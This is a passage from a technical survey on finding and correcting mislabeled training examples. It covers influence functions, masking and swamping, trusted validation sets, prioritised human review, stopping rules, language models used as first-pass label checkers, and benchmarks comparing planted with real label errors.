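Collecting explanations takes a lot of time. Four annotators spent about 40 hours each on the 500 sentence pairs. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) instead had language models write explanations for every possible label and then rate how well each explanation supported its label. A label counted as an error if none of its explanations scored above a threshold. The models did poorly at rating explanations one at a time. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own explanations an average validity of 0.85 when rating them singly and 0.65 when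 rating them side by side.

Removing the labels that the models flagged as errors improved a fine-tuned classifier more than removing the ones that the human annotators flagged. The classifier predicted how a crowd divides its votes among the labels, so the gain shows that its predictions matched the crowd's votes more closely, not that every removed label was wrong.

### Errors that hide one another

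**Masking** occurs when one error hides another. **Swamping** occurs when an error makes a correct example look wrong. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) says that masking causes false negatives and swamping causes false positives. *Outliagnostics* (2019) tests for both by deleting one outlier and checking whether a second example changes. If the second example starts to stand out, that indicates masking, and if it stops standing out, that indicates swamping.

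Adding a sixth point to the earlier regression example produces both effects. The true labels are again y = x, but there are now two examples at x = 10, both with the wrong label 0. The fitted line is y = 2.92 − 0.25x.

| x | Recorded y | Residual | Held-out residual | Externally studentized | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.02 |
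| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0 (wrong) | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0 (wrong) | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.07 |

With one error at x = 10, the held-out residual was −10 and Cook's distance was 17.25. With two errors, they are −0.8 and 0.07, because when one error is deleted, the other keeps the fitted line close to the deleted label. The externally studentized residual found the wrong label in both earlier cases, but here it ranks the correct label at x = 4 first. Deleting both errors together would return the fitted line to y = x.

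The obvious remedy is to delete examples in groups, but according to the Carnegie Mellon notes, checking every group of ten is infeasible, even though checking every example singly is not. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure each example's influence within many random subsets of the data. A masked error stands out in a subset that happens to leave out the other errors, so the highest value across subsets is good at revealing masked errors. The lowest value protects correct examples from swamping, because an example has to look influential in every subset to score high. In one simulation with strong swamping, an ordinary leave-one-out measure flagged nearly all the correct examples, although the target was 5%.

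Another approach is to delete the most influential example, refit the model and repeat. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of finding a set of examples, under 1% of the data, whose removal would reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. Methods that add up the separate effects of single deletions could fail when a few points lay close together and far from the rest. Deleting one example at a time and refitting was the only method to pass every test.

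This procedure's success depends on the analyst having a direction in mind. In the six-point example, an analyst who suspects that the slope should be positive would first delete the example whose removal raises it most, which is one of the wrong labels. This deletion moves the slope from −0.25 to −0.20, and deleting the other wrong label then moves it to 1. An analyst who followed Cook's distance, which has no direction, would first delete the correct label at x = 1.

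When every label in a group is wrong in the same way, the training data don't indicate even the direction of the error. The filter predicts 0.995 for the airline offers because all its evidence indicates spam. Held-out predictions don't help, since holding out one offer leaves 99 others with the same wrong label. The training data would be the same if the offers were spam, so finding the error requires information from outside the data.

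### Influence on trusted examples

That information can come from a trusted set, a few examples whose labels someone has checked carefully. The model's mistakes on this set show which way its predictions are wrong. To find the training examples behind a mistake, we can replace one of the two gradients in the self-influence formula with the gradient at the trusted example. The result estimates how much each training example raised or lowered the loss on that trusted example.

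Suppose the six-point example comes with one trusted example, at x = 10 with the label 10. The fitted line predicts 0.42 there. Deleting either mislabeled point raises the prediction to 0.80, and deleting any of the four correct ones lowers it. Influence on the trusted example therefore separates the wrong labels from the correct ones perfectly, which no score in the table did.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tried this on image classifiers. They took the 11,791 training images of 4s and 9s from MNIST and changed the labels on 20% of the 9s to "4". They trained a small network with three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and approximated the Hessian by its diagonal. For each training image, they averaged its influence on the loss over all the test images the network misclassified.

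At a cutoff of 0.5, the method flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and 0.40% of the others. About 1,190 labels were wrong, so these rates imply a precision of roughly 96%. For one misclassified 9, all ten of the most harmful training images had changed labels.

The second test used chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. Changed labels again tended to have higher scores, but many correct ones scored high as well. For the one misclassified scan shown in detail, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. That is above chance, since fewer than 20% of all labels were changed, but a single scan is little evidence. Some of the other harmful images had odd patterns or artifacts.

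Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their shortcut of computing the Hessian for only the last layer may be partly to blame. An experiment by Feldman and Zhang makes this plausible. When they retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network on each random subset, 38 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers. The X-ray task was also harder, and Jørgensen and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

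Neither test involved a consistent group error. The changed labels were a random fifth of the 9s, so the other four-fifths still had the right label and contradicted the errors. In the airline example, an offer with a trusted label would reveal the problem immediately, because the filter gives it a 99.5% chance of being spam. Tracing the problem to the mislabeled offers is harder, because the training example's residual is a factor in its influence. That residual is only 0.005 for each mislabeled offer, so each one seems to have moved the trusted offer's prediction by about 0.00005. The mislabeled offers would still rank highest by influence in this simple filter, where other groups have no effect on them, but a fixed cutoff could miss them all.

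The trusted labels also have to come from a better process than the training labels. If the same users had labeled both sets, the filter would appear to make no mistakes on airline offers.

### The influence of groups and annotators

Deleting one of the three near-duplicates lowers the filter's prediction for them only from 0.875 to 0.83, but deleting all three lowers it to 0.5. Their first-order influences add up to a predicted change of 0.09, while the actual change is 0.375.

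Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived the size of this gap for identical copies of one example. To a close approximation,

effect of deleting k copies = summed influence / (1 − kh)

where h is the leverage of one copy. For the three near-duplicates, 1 − 3 × 0.25 is 0.25, so the true effect is four times the estimate. For the 100 airline offers, it is 101 times. The error is greatest when few other examples resemble the deleted ones, which is also when a group of wrong labels has the most control over its own predictions.

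Influence can thus rank groups in the wrong order, and Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which it did. It ranked groups much more accurately on real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and formed 1,700 groups in each, containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of similar examples, and others were random or had especially high or low influence. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predicted effects were usually too small. The researchers could not fully explain why influence worked so well on real data, and they did not test neural networks.

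A group can also be all the examples from one annotator. Koh and colleagues studied MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs for which crowd workers wrote the second sentence to fit a given label. The predicted effect of removing a worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effect. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. Some workers improved the model on one genre of text and made it worse on another, so a single score per annotator can hide this difference. The model was weak, with a test accuracy of 50.4% on three classes.

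High influence does not show that an annotator is careless or that a single label is wrong. In another dataset, hand-written rules had labeled sentences by whether a chemical causes a disease. Koh and colleagues knew how accurate each rule was, and found that accuracy did not predict a rule's influence on test performance. The number of sentences a rule had labeled did predict its influence, at least partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing one that had labeled many sentences changed the balance between the classes.

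## Ordering examples for human review

A person who checks labels in random order finds wrong ones only as often as they occur. Checking the highest-scoring examples first can find many more for the same effort, and each correction can also improve the scores of the examples that remain. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train a model on the current labels, and get predictions that don't reflect memorized labels, for example by holding examples out or stopping early.
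2. Score every example that nobody has reviewed yet.
3. Put these examples in a *priority queue*, a data structure that always returns the item with the highest score.
4. Take a batch from the queue and have a person check each label.
5. Correct the wrong labels, and mark every checked example as reviewed.
6. Retrain, rescore the remaining examples and take the next batch. Stop when another batch would cost more than it is worth.

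Without the marking in step 5, correct but rare examples would return to the top of the queue in every round.

### Why rescoring matters

Correcting one error can expose others that it was masking. In the six-point regression example, the two wrong labels at x = 10 each have a residual of only −0.4. If a reviewer corrects one to 10, the other's residual changes from −0.4 to −5.2 and its held-out residual from −0.8 to −10. The remaining wrong label then ranks first by either measure.

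Rescoring also clears correct examples. In the earlier five-point case where only the label at x = 4 was wrong, the correct label at x = 10 had the highest Cook's distance. Once a reviewer corrects the label at x = 4, every residual is zero, so the reviewer no longer has a reason to check x = 10.

Smaller batches take more advantage of this effect but require more retraining. In *Chef*, Wu, Weimer and Davidson (2020) compared one batch of 100 examples with ten batches of 10 on six datasets. With the labels their method suggested, smaller batches raised the F1 score by at most 0.002, which was less than the reported uncertainty. The test had little chance of showing a larger gain because the reviewers cleaned only 100 labels in training sets of about 12,000 to 78,000 examples.

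Wu and colleagues speed up rescoring by calculating how far each example's score could have changed since the first round, then recomputing only the scores that could still reach the top of the queue. On a set of chest X-rays, this cut the time for choosing the next ten examples from 151 seconds to 2.8 seconds. The method always chose the same examples as a full recalculation, but their proof covers only models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum.

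### The spam experiment

Koh and Liang tested self-influence as a way to order emails for review. They trained a logistic regression model on the words in each email, using the Enron1 spam dataset with 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails and simulated a reviewer who checked emails in a given order and corrected every flipped label. They compared three orders: highest self-influence first, highest training loss first, and random. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels.

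Checking emails in order of self-influence found more of the flipped labels than checking the same number in order of training loss, and test accuracy recovered sooner. Both orders did better than random order, in which a reviewer who checks 10% of the emails finds about 41 of the 415 flipped labels. Koh and Liang plotted the gap between self-influence and training loss but gave no number for it.

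Part of the gap may come from using training loss rather than held-out loss. A mislabeled email with rare words can have a low training loss, and the leverage-like term in self-influence partly makes up for this. Held-out loss would avoid the problem, but Koh and Liang did not include it in the comparison. Loss takes little computation and can be hard to beat. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), which ran a similar test with 40% of labels changed, calls ordering by loss a "simple but effective baseline".

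*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used the same emails, with 500 clean labels and 20% of the others flipped. Its method looked for training emails that explained the model's mistakes on the clean ones, choosing them as a set to limit duplication. It found more label errors than self-influence at every stage. Both methods trained on the clean emails, but only this one used them to direct the search.

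Reviewers can order a queue to find as many wrong labels as possible or to improve the model as quickly as possible, and these goals can conflict. *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (2021) flipped 15% of the Enron1 labels and selected training data by its effect on validation performance. The method missed some wrong labels because they barely affected the model, yet the resulting model was about as accurate as those from the best competing methods. Two other methods found a decent share of the errors but selected such unbalanced training data that accuracy fell. Correcting labels instead of discarding examples avoids that problem.

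### Infl and CINCER

Unlike ordinary influence, *Infl*, the scoring method in Chef, can suggest a better label, because it estimates what happens if the label changes. Let v be the gradient of the average loss on a small set of checked validation examples, g the example's gradient with its current label, and g′ its gradient with a proposed label. By the same argument as for deletion,

change in validation loss ≈ −vᵀH⁻¹(g′ − g)/n

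where H is the Hessian and n the number of training examples. Infl calculates this for every unreviewed example and every possible label. It puts the examples with the largest predicted reduction in loss first and suggests the label that produces the reduction. Wu and colleagues designed it for labels that automatic rules had produced as probabilities. They gave unreviewed examples a weight of 0.8 and reviewed ones a weight of 1, which changes g to 0.8g in the formula.

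With two classes and equal weights, changing a label from 1 to 0 changes the gradient by (p − 0)x − (p − 1)x = x. The prediction p cancels, so an example can score high even when its residual is tiny. In the earlier group of 100 airline offers that users had all marked as spam, deleting one offer changes the prediction for a trusted offer by about 0.00005, while relabeling it changes the prediction by 1/101, or about 0.01. But Infl would give the same score to any email in that group marked as spam, rightly or wrongly. It measures whether relabeling would help, so a person still has to decide whether the new label is correct.

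Wu and colleagues compared 100 labels suggested by Infl with the reference labels on each of three medical image datasets, and 79, 89 and 95 matched. The model improved very little. The largest F1 gain across all six datasets was from 0.649 to 0.670, on airline tweets, and the other gains were below 0.006. On one set of chest X-rays, Infl's labels produced a slightly higher F1 score than the majority vote of three simulated annotators, who each erred 5% of the time, even though only 79 of the 100 Infl labels compared matched the reference. Wu and colleagues point out that the reference labels, which came from an automatic tool, contain errors. Infl also chose its labels to reduce validation loss, so a good score does not show that the labels were correct.

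*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2021) presents CINCER, a method that checks labels as they arrive one at a time and shows the reviewer why a label is suspicious. For each new example, CINCER subtracts the predicted probability of the recorded label from that of the most probable class. If the difference is at least 0.2, it searches the training examples labeled with the predicted class for a counterexample, the one whose removal would most increase the probability of the suspicious label, as estimated with influence functions. The reviewer sees both examples and can relabel either.

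Suppose a new image arrives with the label "1", but the model predicts 7. If the counterexample is a correctly labeled 7, it supports the suspicion that the new label is wrong. If the new label is right, the counterexample may be an old labeling error that caused the wrong prediction. Correcting that error keeps the model from relying on similar errors later.

Teso and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in five datasets. CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more examples than two alternatives, one that showed no counterexample and one that deleted the counterexample when the new label was right. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with about 50% for the others, and about 95% of its questions involved at least one wrong label. The reviewer answered a similar number of questions with every method, but each CINCER question covers two labels, so it takes more checking than a question without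 a counterexample. The version that deletes counterexamples is therefore the better comparison, and CINCER also produced more accurate models than that version.

### How many flagged labels are wrong

When errors are rare, most flagged labels can be correct, as an earlier example showed. If r is the noise rate, c the share of wrong labels that a detector flags and f the share of correct labels that it flags, then

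precision = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

The next table compares the detector from that example, which flags 90% of errors and 10% of correct labels, with one that flags only 0.4% of correct labels, roughly what Jørgensen and colleagues achieved on their altered handwritten digits. The dataset again has 10,000 labels:

| Noise rate | Errors flagged | Correct labels flagged, f = 10% | Precision | Correct labels flagged, f = 0.4% | Precision |
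|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 36 | 96% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 40 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 40 | 18% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a label is wrong by c/f, which is 9 for one detector and 225 for the other. Raising c from 90% to 100% would increase these figures by only a ninth, while halving f would double them. A detector tested with 20% or 40% planted errors can therefore produce a much larger share of false flags on a carefully labeled dataset, even if c and f stay the same, because the odds of an error are lower to begin with.

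Precision also falls as the review proceeds, because each round removes errors and leaves a cleaner dataset. Guo's study of the ImageNet validation set, where 11.1% of labels are wrong, shows how steep the fall can be. The precision in the last two rows of this table follows from the published figures:

| Images | Share of the set | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All 66 classifiers contradict the label | 4% | 61% |
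| Other images that one ResNet-50 network gets wrong | 21% | about 22% |
| Images that the ResNet-50 gets right | 75% | about 5% |

### When to stop

A check is worth making while

precision × value of a correction > cost of a check

If correcting a label is worth the effort of ten checks, the reviewer should check the next batch only if more than 10% of its labels are expected to be wrong. On ImageNet, the reviewer would check the top two groups in the table and stop before the third. A reviewer who instead used the share of wrong labels among all those checked so far would check all 50,000 images, because that share never falls below 11.1%.

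Single batches give noisy estimates of the error rate. If 10% of the labels in a long stretch of the queue are wrong, a batch of 100 will often contain from 4 to 16 errors, so it is safer to average over several batches before deciding to stop.

Corrections also differ in value. Suppose one email has a 50% chance of being mislabeled, and correcting an error there would prevent one misfiled message a month. Another has a 10% chance, but correcting an error there would prevent 20. The expected gains are 0.5 and 2 messages a month, so the reviewer should check the second email first. A held-out residual can help estimate the chance of an error, and influence on validation examples can help estimate the value of a correction. If both estimates are good, ranking examples by their product gives a better order than ranking by either alone.

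Teso and colleagues similarly say that the threshold for asking a reviewer should depend on how burdensome a question is compared with how harmful the noise is. Wu and colleagues stop when the model reaches the required performance, which suits someone who cares about the model more than the dataset.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so checking more examples can make a dataset worse even if the checks are free. Suppose a reviewer gives the wrong answer 5% of the time in a two-class task, and the answer replaces the recorded label. In a batch where 5% of the labels are wrong, the reviewer corrects 95% of the wrong labels and spoils 5% of the correct ones. Both come to 4.75% of the batch, so the number of errors stays the same. If fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong, the review adds more errors than it removes. Wu and colleagues cite error rates of 3% to 5%, and sometimes up to 30%, for experts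 who label medical images.

### Estimating the errors that remain

When reviewers stop finding errors in the queue, there may be none left, or the remaining errors may have low scores. In the ImageNet table, the images that the ResNet-50 gets right contain over a third of the wrong labels. Reviewing only high-scoring examples cannot reveal low-scoring errors, so the reviewer also needs an audit sample drawn at random from the unchecked labels.

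In the example of 10,000 labels with 10% noise, a reviewer who checks all 1,800 labels flagged by the weaker detector corrects 900 errors and leaves 100 among the other 8,200. The reviewer doesn't know how many remain but can estimate the number from a random sample. A sample of 400 would contain about five errors, which gives an estimate of 1.25%, or about 100 remaining errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 2.9%, or roughly 30 to 240 errors, so the detector's recall is between 79% and 96%. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the remaining noise rate could still be as high as 1%.

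Random sampling matters most when errors are systematic. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labeled documents, argues that confident learning, the margin method and ranking by loss all assume that errors are rare. In this collection, errors were frequent and consistent because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on the labels learned the mistaken convention and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence. The auditors therefore wrote criteria for each label and used human review to establish the error rate.

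The people who check the audit sample can also miss errors. Guo had one annotator label images from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that a classifier repeatedly got wrong. Based on the annotator's labels, an estimated 41% of the recorded labels were wrong in the part of the collection that did not come from ImageNet's validation set. Correcting for errors the annotator had missed raised the estimate to 57%.

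### What reviewers see and how they answer

In a blind review, the reviewer labels the example without seeing the recorded label or the model's suggestion. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used this design for text datasets. Two experts independently labeled shuffled examples, then discussed their disagreements. Blind review keeps the answers independent of the labels being checked, but the reviewer gets no help with classes that are easy to forget.

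Suggestions from a model are useful when reviewers must choose among 1,000 classes. For a new set of ImageNet validation labels, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, showed seven trained annotators the 20 classes a model rated most probable, with example images of each. They acknowledge that this may have biased the annotators. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes the same kind of display and reports that it prevented many omissions. Neither study measured the bias by giving the same images to annotators who saw no predictions. A compromise is to collect the reviewer's answer before showing the suggestion, then record whether the reviewer changes it.

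Reviewers can't check some labels just by looking at the example again. Volkov and colleagues found a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" that was really a sidewinder, a species that looks nearly identical to a non-expert. They confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also cite a finding that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels for such fine distinctions, because a majority vote reduces random mistakes but not mistakes that everyone shares.

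For random mistakes, extra reviewers are most useful where the first ones disagree. Suppose each reviewer errs 5% of the time, independently, in a two-class task. A majority of three is then wrong 0.7% of the time. Asking two people first, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same result with an average of 2.1 checks per example instead of 3. The real gain is likely to be smaller, since people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult examples.

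The answer form should let the reviewer say that both labels fit, that neither does, or that the example is ambiguous. If reviewers have to pick one label, an ambiguous example will look like either an error or a confirmed label. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked sentences paired with translations into formal logic. They judged 18% of the items in one dataset and 51% in another to be ambiguous, meaning that more than one translation was defensible. In 10% and 13% of cases, the two reviewers disagreed about whether an item was ambiguous, slightly more often than they disagreed about whether the translation was correct.

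Ambiguous examples also take more time, because they tend to need several opinions. Active label cleaning, which Bernhardt and colleagues proposed in 2022, therefore ranks examples by both how likely the label is to be wrong and how hard the example is to label. Reviewers see clear mistakes first and leave disputed cases until there is time for more annotators.

Reviewers may have to revisit their early decisions. Volkov and colleagues expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but new difficult cases kept appearing, and they revised the class definitions several times. They then began a second pass over the whole set with the final guidelines.

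### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can check every label before a person sees any of them. If it was not trained on the labels under review, it has not learned their systematic errors, so it could flag the airline offers that a filter trained on those labels would miss. But it may have systematic errors of its own.

Nahum and colleagues averaged the predictions of four language models, each run with four prompts, on whether a text is consistent with a source. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets, and experts checked every label that conflicted with the models' predictions. The last column, precision, is the second column of figures divided by the first.

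| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The models' confidence was useful for ordering the disputed labels. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The study could not measure recall because the experts did not check labels that the models accepted. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

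Newer models can still miss most of the errors in a difficult dataset. Guo used two vision–language models, which take both images and text, to check ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified. This check found 4.0% of the labels wrong, while a human working blind found 10%, with a confidence interval of 5% to 16%. In *LAMUS* (2026), a study of legal texts, a GPT model flagged sentences whose labels differed from its own, and people reread each one in context. This reduced the number of mislabeled sentences by nearly one-fifth.

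Volkov and colleagues report that on difficult ImageNet images where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. That rate is high enough to make such disagreements well worth reviewing, but too low to justify changing labels automatically.

Brunello and colleagues tested a system in which a language model judges each logical translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposes a replacement for any it does not accept. People then review malformed outputs first, followed by uncertain, incorrect and correct ones. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, marked only about 3% of correct translations as incorrect. In simulations with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, the FOLIO dataset reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked 20% of it, compared with 76% in random order. For the other dataset, MALLS, the figures were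 5% and 76%.

Better ordering explains only part of this reduction in human review. FOLIO started with 42.5% of its translations wrong, so reaching 90% accuracy requires correcting at least 32.5% of the items. Checking 20% can't correct that many, so the model's automatic replacements must have fixed the rest.

Those replacements are riskier in a clean dataset. On 213 translations that were already correct, the system reduced accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. With a noise rate of 1%, it could therefore introduce more errors than the dataset already had. Brunello and colleagues recommend using a small calibration set to check how often the model rejects correct labels before applying the method to new data.

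## What detection studies found with planted and with real errors

Most detectors appear to perform better on planted errors than on real ones, partly because the two kinds of error differ and partly because of how studies choose and measure them.

### Random flips and self-influence

The usual planted-error test for influence scores changes 10% of the labels at random. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, did this with image data, retrained the network on the altered labels and ranked the training images by self-influence. They counted how many of the changed labels were in the top 10% to 50% of the ranking. They argue that self-influence is a better guide for reviewers than the size of the loss, but did not test the two against each other.

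Zhu and Cangelosi also ranked the 60,000 MNIST training images, with their original labels, by self-influence. They judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabeled or ambiguous. Two images labeled 3, for example, look more like badly formed 8s, and one labeled 2 is barely legible. This suggests that self-influence can find real problems, at least at the top of the ranking. But 20 images are only 0.03% of the training set, and the researchers made the judgments themselves, knowing that the images had scored high.

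Randomly flipped labels can be hard to find. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) changed 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 ImageNet images and trained two networks on it. They ranked the images by self-influence, using TracIn and TRAK, and then gave each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own weight in the score. They learned these weights by adjusting them so that the training examples a method already ranked as most influential stood out more. This doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong.

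| Network | Score | AUROC | AUROC with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer | TracIn | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Vision transformer | TRAK | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Without the weights, TracIn on ResNet-18 was barely better than chance. The AUROC of 0.970 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, came from a network in which only the last layer was trainable. One possible explanation, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that their networks memorized many of the wrong labels, which would shrink the residuals that self-influence depends on.

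Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, address the problem of small residuals. Their method starts from a copy of the dataset whose labels carry no information, moves the labels step by step to their recorded values, and adds up each example's influence along the way. An example can therefore score high even if the final model fits it exactly. They report that the method identified mislabeled examples better than influence functions, TracIn and TRAK did.

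Uniform label flips make it easy to tell a wrong label from a pattern. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If 20% of the labels flip uniformly, the 100 mislabeled images from each class spread over the 99 other classes, about one in each, so almost nothing in the data supports any particular mistake. If all 100 get the same wrong label instead, the network has 100 examples from which to learn the mistake as a rule.

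### A benchmark of 25 scores

Pickler and colleagues measured how much this matters. They noticed that most detection methods that use a network's predictions combine the same few ingredients, so they described each method by three choices:

- **Gathering**: whether the predictions come from a network that trained on the example or from one that did not.
- **Disagreement measure**: how to compare a prediction with the recorded label. The options include the loss, the logit margin, and simply whether the most probable class differs from the label.
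- **Aggregation**: how to turn the predictions from many epochs into one score, for example by using only the last epoch or by averaging.

The average margin of Pleiss and colleagues combines ordinary training, the logit margin and a plain average over epochs. Pickler and colleagues tested eight of the combinations that nobody seemed to have tried. They compared 25 scores in all, including several versions of confident learning.

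For each method, reviewers check exactly as many labels as there are errors. The score is the share of errors missed, which is 0% for a perfect ranking. A random ranking misses 80% when the noise rate is 20%. The benchmark assumes that reviewers correct every wrong label they check, so it measures detection, not the accuracy of a retrained model.

The 17 test settings cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with planted errors, three image datasets with real errors, and seven tabular datasets with 20% uniform label flips. The tabular datasets range from about 1,100 credit card transactions to 44,000 readings from electric motors. Pickler and colleagues decided how long to train using accuracy on held-out examples with equally noisy labels, since clean labels are rarely available in practice.

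The next table shows the share of label errors missed in image data. "One-way flips" means that all mislabeled examples from a class are given the label of one other class. The confident learning column uses held-out predictions and the class thresholds described earlier.

| Dataset and errors | Noise rate | Loss at last epoch | Average loss | Margin of average probabilities | Confident learning |
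|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform flips | 20% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one-way flips | 20% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform flips | 20% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 9.5% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-100, one-way flips | 20% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 17.7% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 33.9% | 26.3% | 23.4% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, any wrong label | 40% | 15.8% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 27.8% |
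| Clothing1M | 38% | 32.3% | 32.1% | 28.4% | 41.6% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 35.1% | 66.3% |

The most reliable score was one of the new combinations. It averages each class's probability over all epochs of ordinary training, then takes the margin:

score = ln(largest average probability among the other classes) − ln(average probability of the recorded class)

Averaging a label's probability across epochs, rather than its loss, limits the effect of a single bad epoch. Suppose a correct label has a probability of 0.9 in three epochs and 0.001 in a fourth, while a wrong label has a probability of 0.2 in all four. Their average losses are 1.81 and 1.61, so the correct label looks more suspicious. Their average probabilities are 0.68 and 0.20, which correctly makes the wrong label the more suspicious one.

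The margin helps distinguish hard but correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones. In a dataset with 100 classes, a hard image might have a probability of 0.15 for its recorded class and at most 0.10 for any other. An image mislabeled by a one-way flip might have 0.2 for its recorded class and 0.8 for its true one. The hard image has the higher loss (1.90 against 1.61) but the lower margin (−0.4 against 1.4). On CIFAR-100 with one-way flips, computing the margin instead of the loss from the same average probabilities cut the share of missed errors from 41.4% to 17.7%.

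This score missed the fewest errors in three of the four settings with real errors, and it was within one percentage point of the best in all six image settings with planted errors. It did less well against other methods on tabular data. On a set of fetal heart recordings, it missed 30.6% of the errors, while a method that clusters examples by their margins during training missed 20.9%. But that method was erratic in other settings, and it received the true noise rate, which a developer would not know.

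Confident learning returns a set of flagged labels instead of a complete ranking, so a fixed number of checks could put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison in which confident learning set the number of labels to check for both methods. The margin score still missed fewer errors than confident learning in all ten image settings.

Averaging margins over training can replace cross-validation. On a tabular dataset of human movements, the network had memorized many wrong labels by the last epoch, and its final margins missed 31.8% of the errors. Held-out predictions reduced this to 25.7%, while averaging the margins over ordinary training reduced it to 7.7%. Pickler and colleagues suggest that held-out predictions do worse because each model trains on less data and because one fold's model may be more confident than another's.

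The benchmark includes no influence or gradient scores, so it can't show whether self-influence would have beaten the margin. But simple loss scores were competitive under uniform flips. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, the average loss missed only 0.3 percentage points more errors than the margin of average probabilities. The average loss also beat the last-epoch loss in six of the eight settings in the table. So if a neural-network study compares self-influence only with the final loss, or with no loss score at all, averaging the loss might also provide the improvement attributed to influence.

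### Human errors on the same images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N contain the same photographs, and the benchmark used the same type of network on both, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of planted and human errors. The best score missed 7.2% of the errors when 20% of the labels were flipped uniformly, and 5.7% when 50% were. It missed 12.6% when human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the images. The noise rate can't explain the gap, because 40% lies between the two planted rates.

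A preference for particular wrong classes doesn't seem to explain it either, since the same score missed only 6.1% of the one-way flips. The most likely remaining cause is that people mislabel images that are hard to classify, and the network is also unsure about those images.

In the part of Clothing1M that experts checked, one class has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Most methods did no better than chance on that class. The formula for noisy probabilities would suggest this result, because the training data support the wrong labels more strongly than the right ones.

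### Real errors in ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues searched ten well-known test sets with confident learning, and crowd workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged labels on average. As in the ImageNet check described earlier, an error counted as confirmed if fewer than three of five workers agreed with the recorded label. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which have millions of examples, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged labels.

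| Test set | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as errors | Workers agreed on the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15% | 10% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 20% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |
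| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 42% |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | 93 | 88% | 24% |
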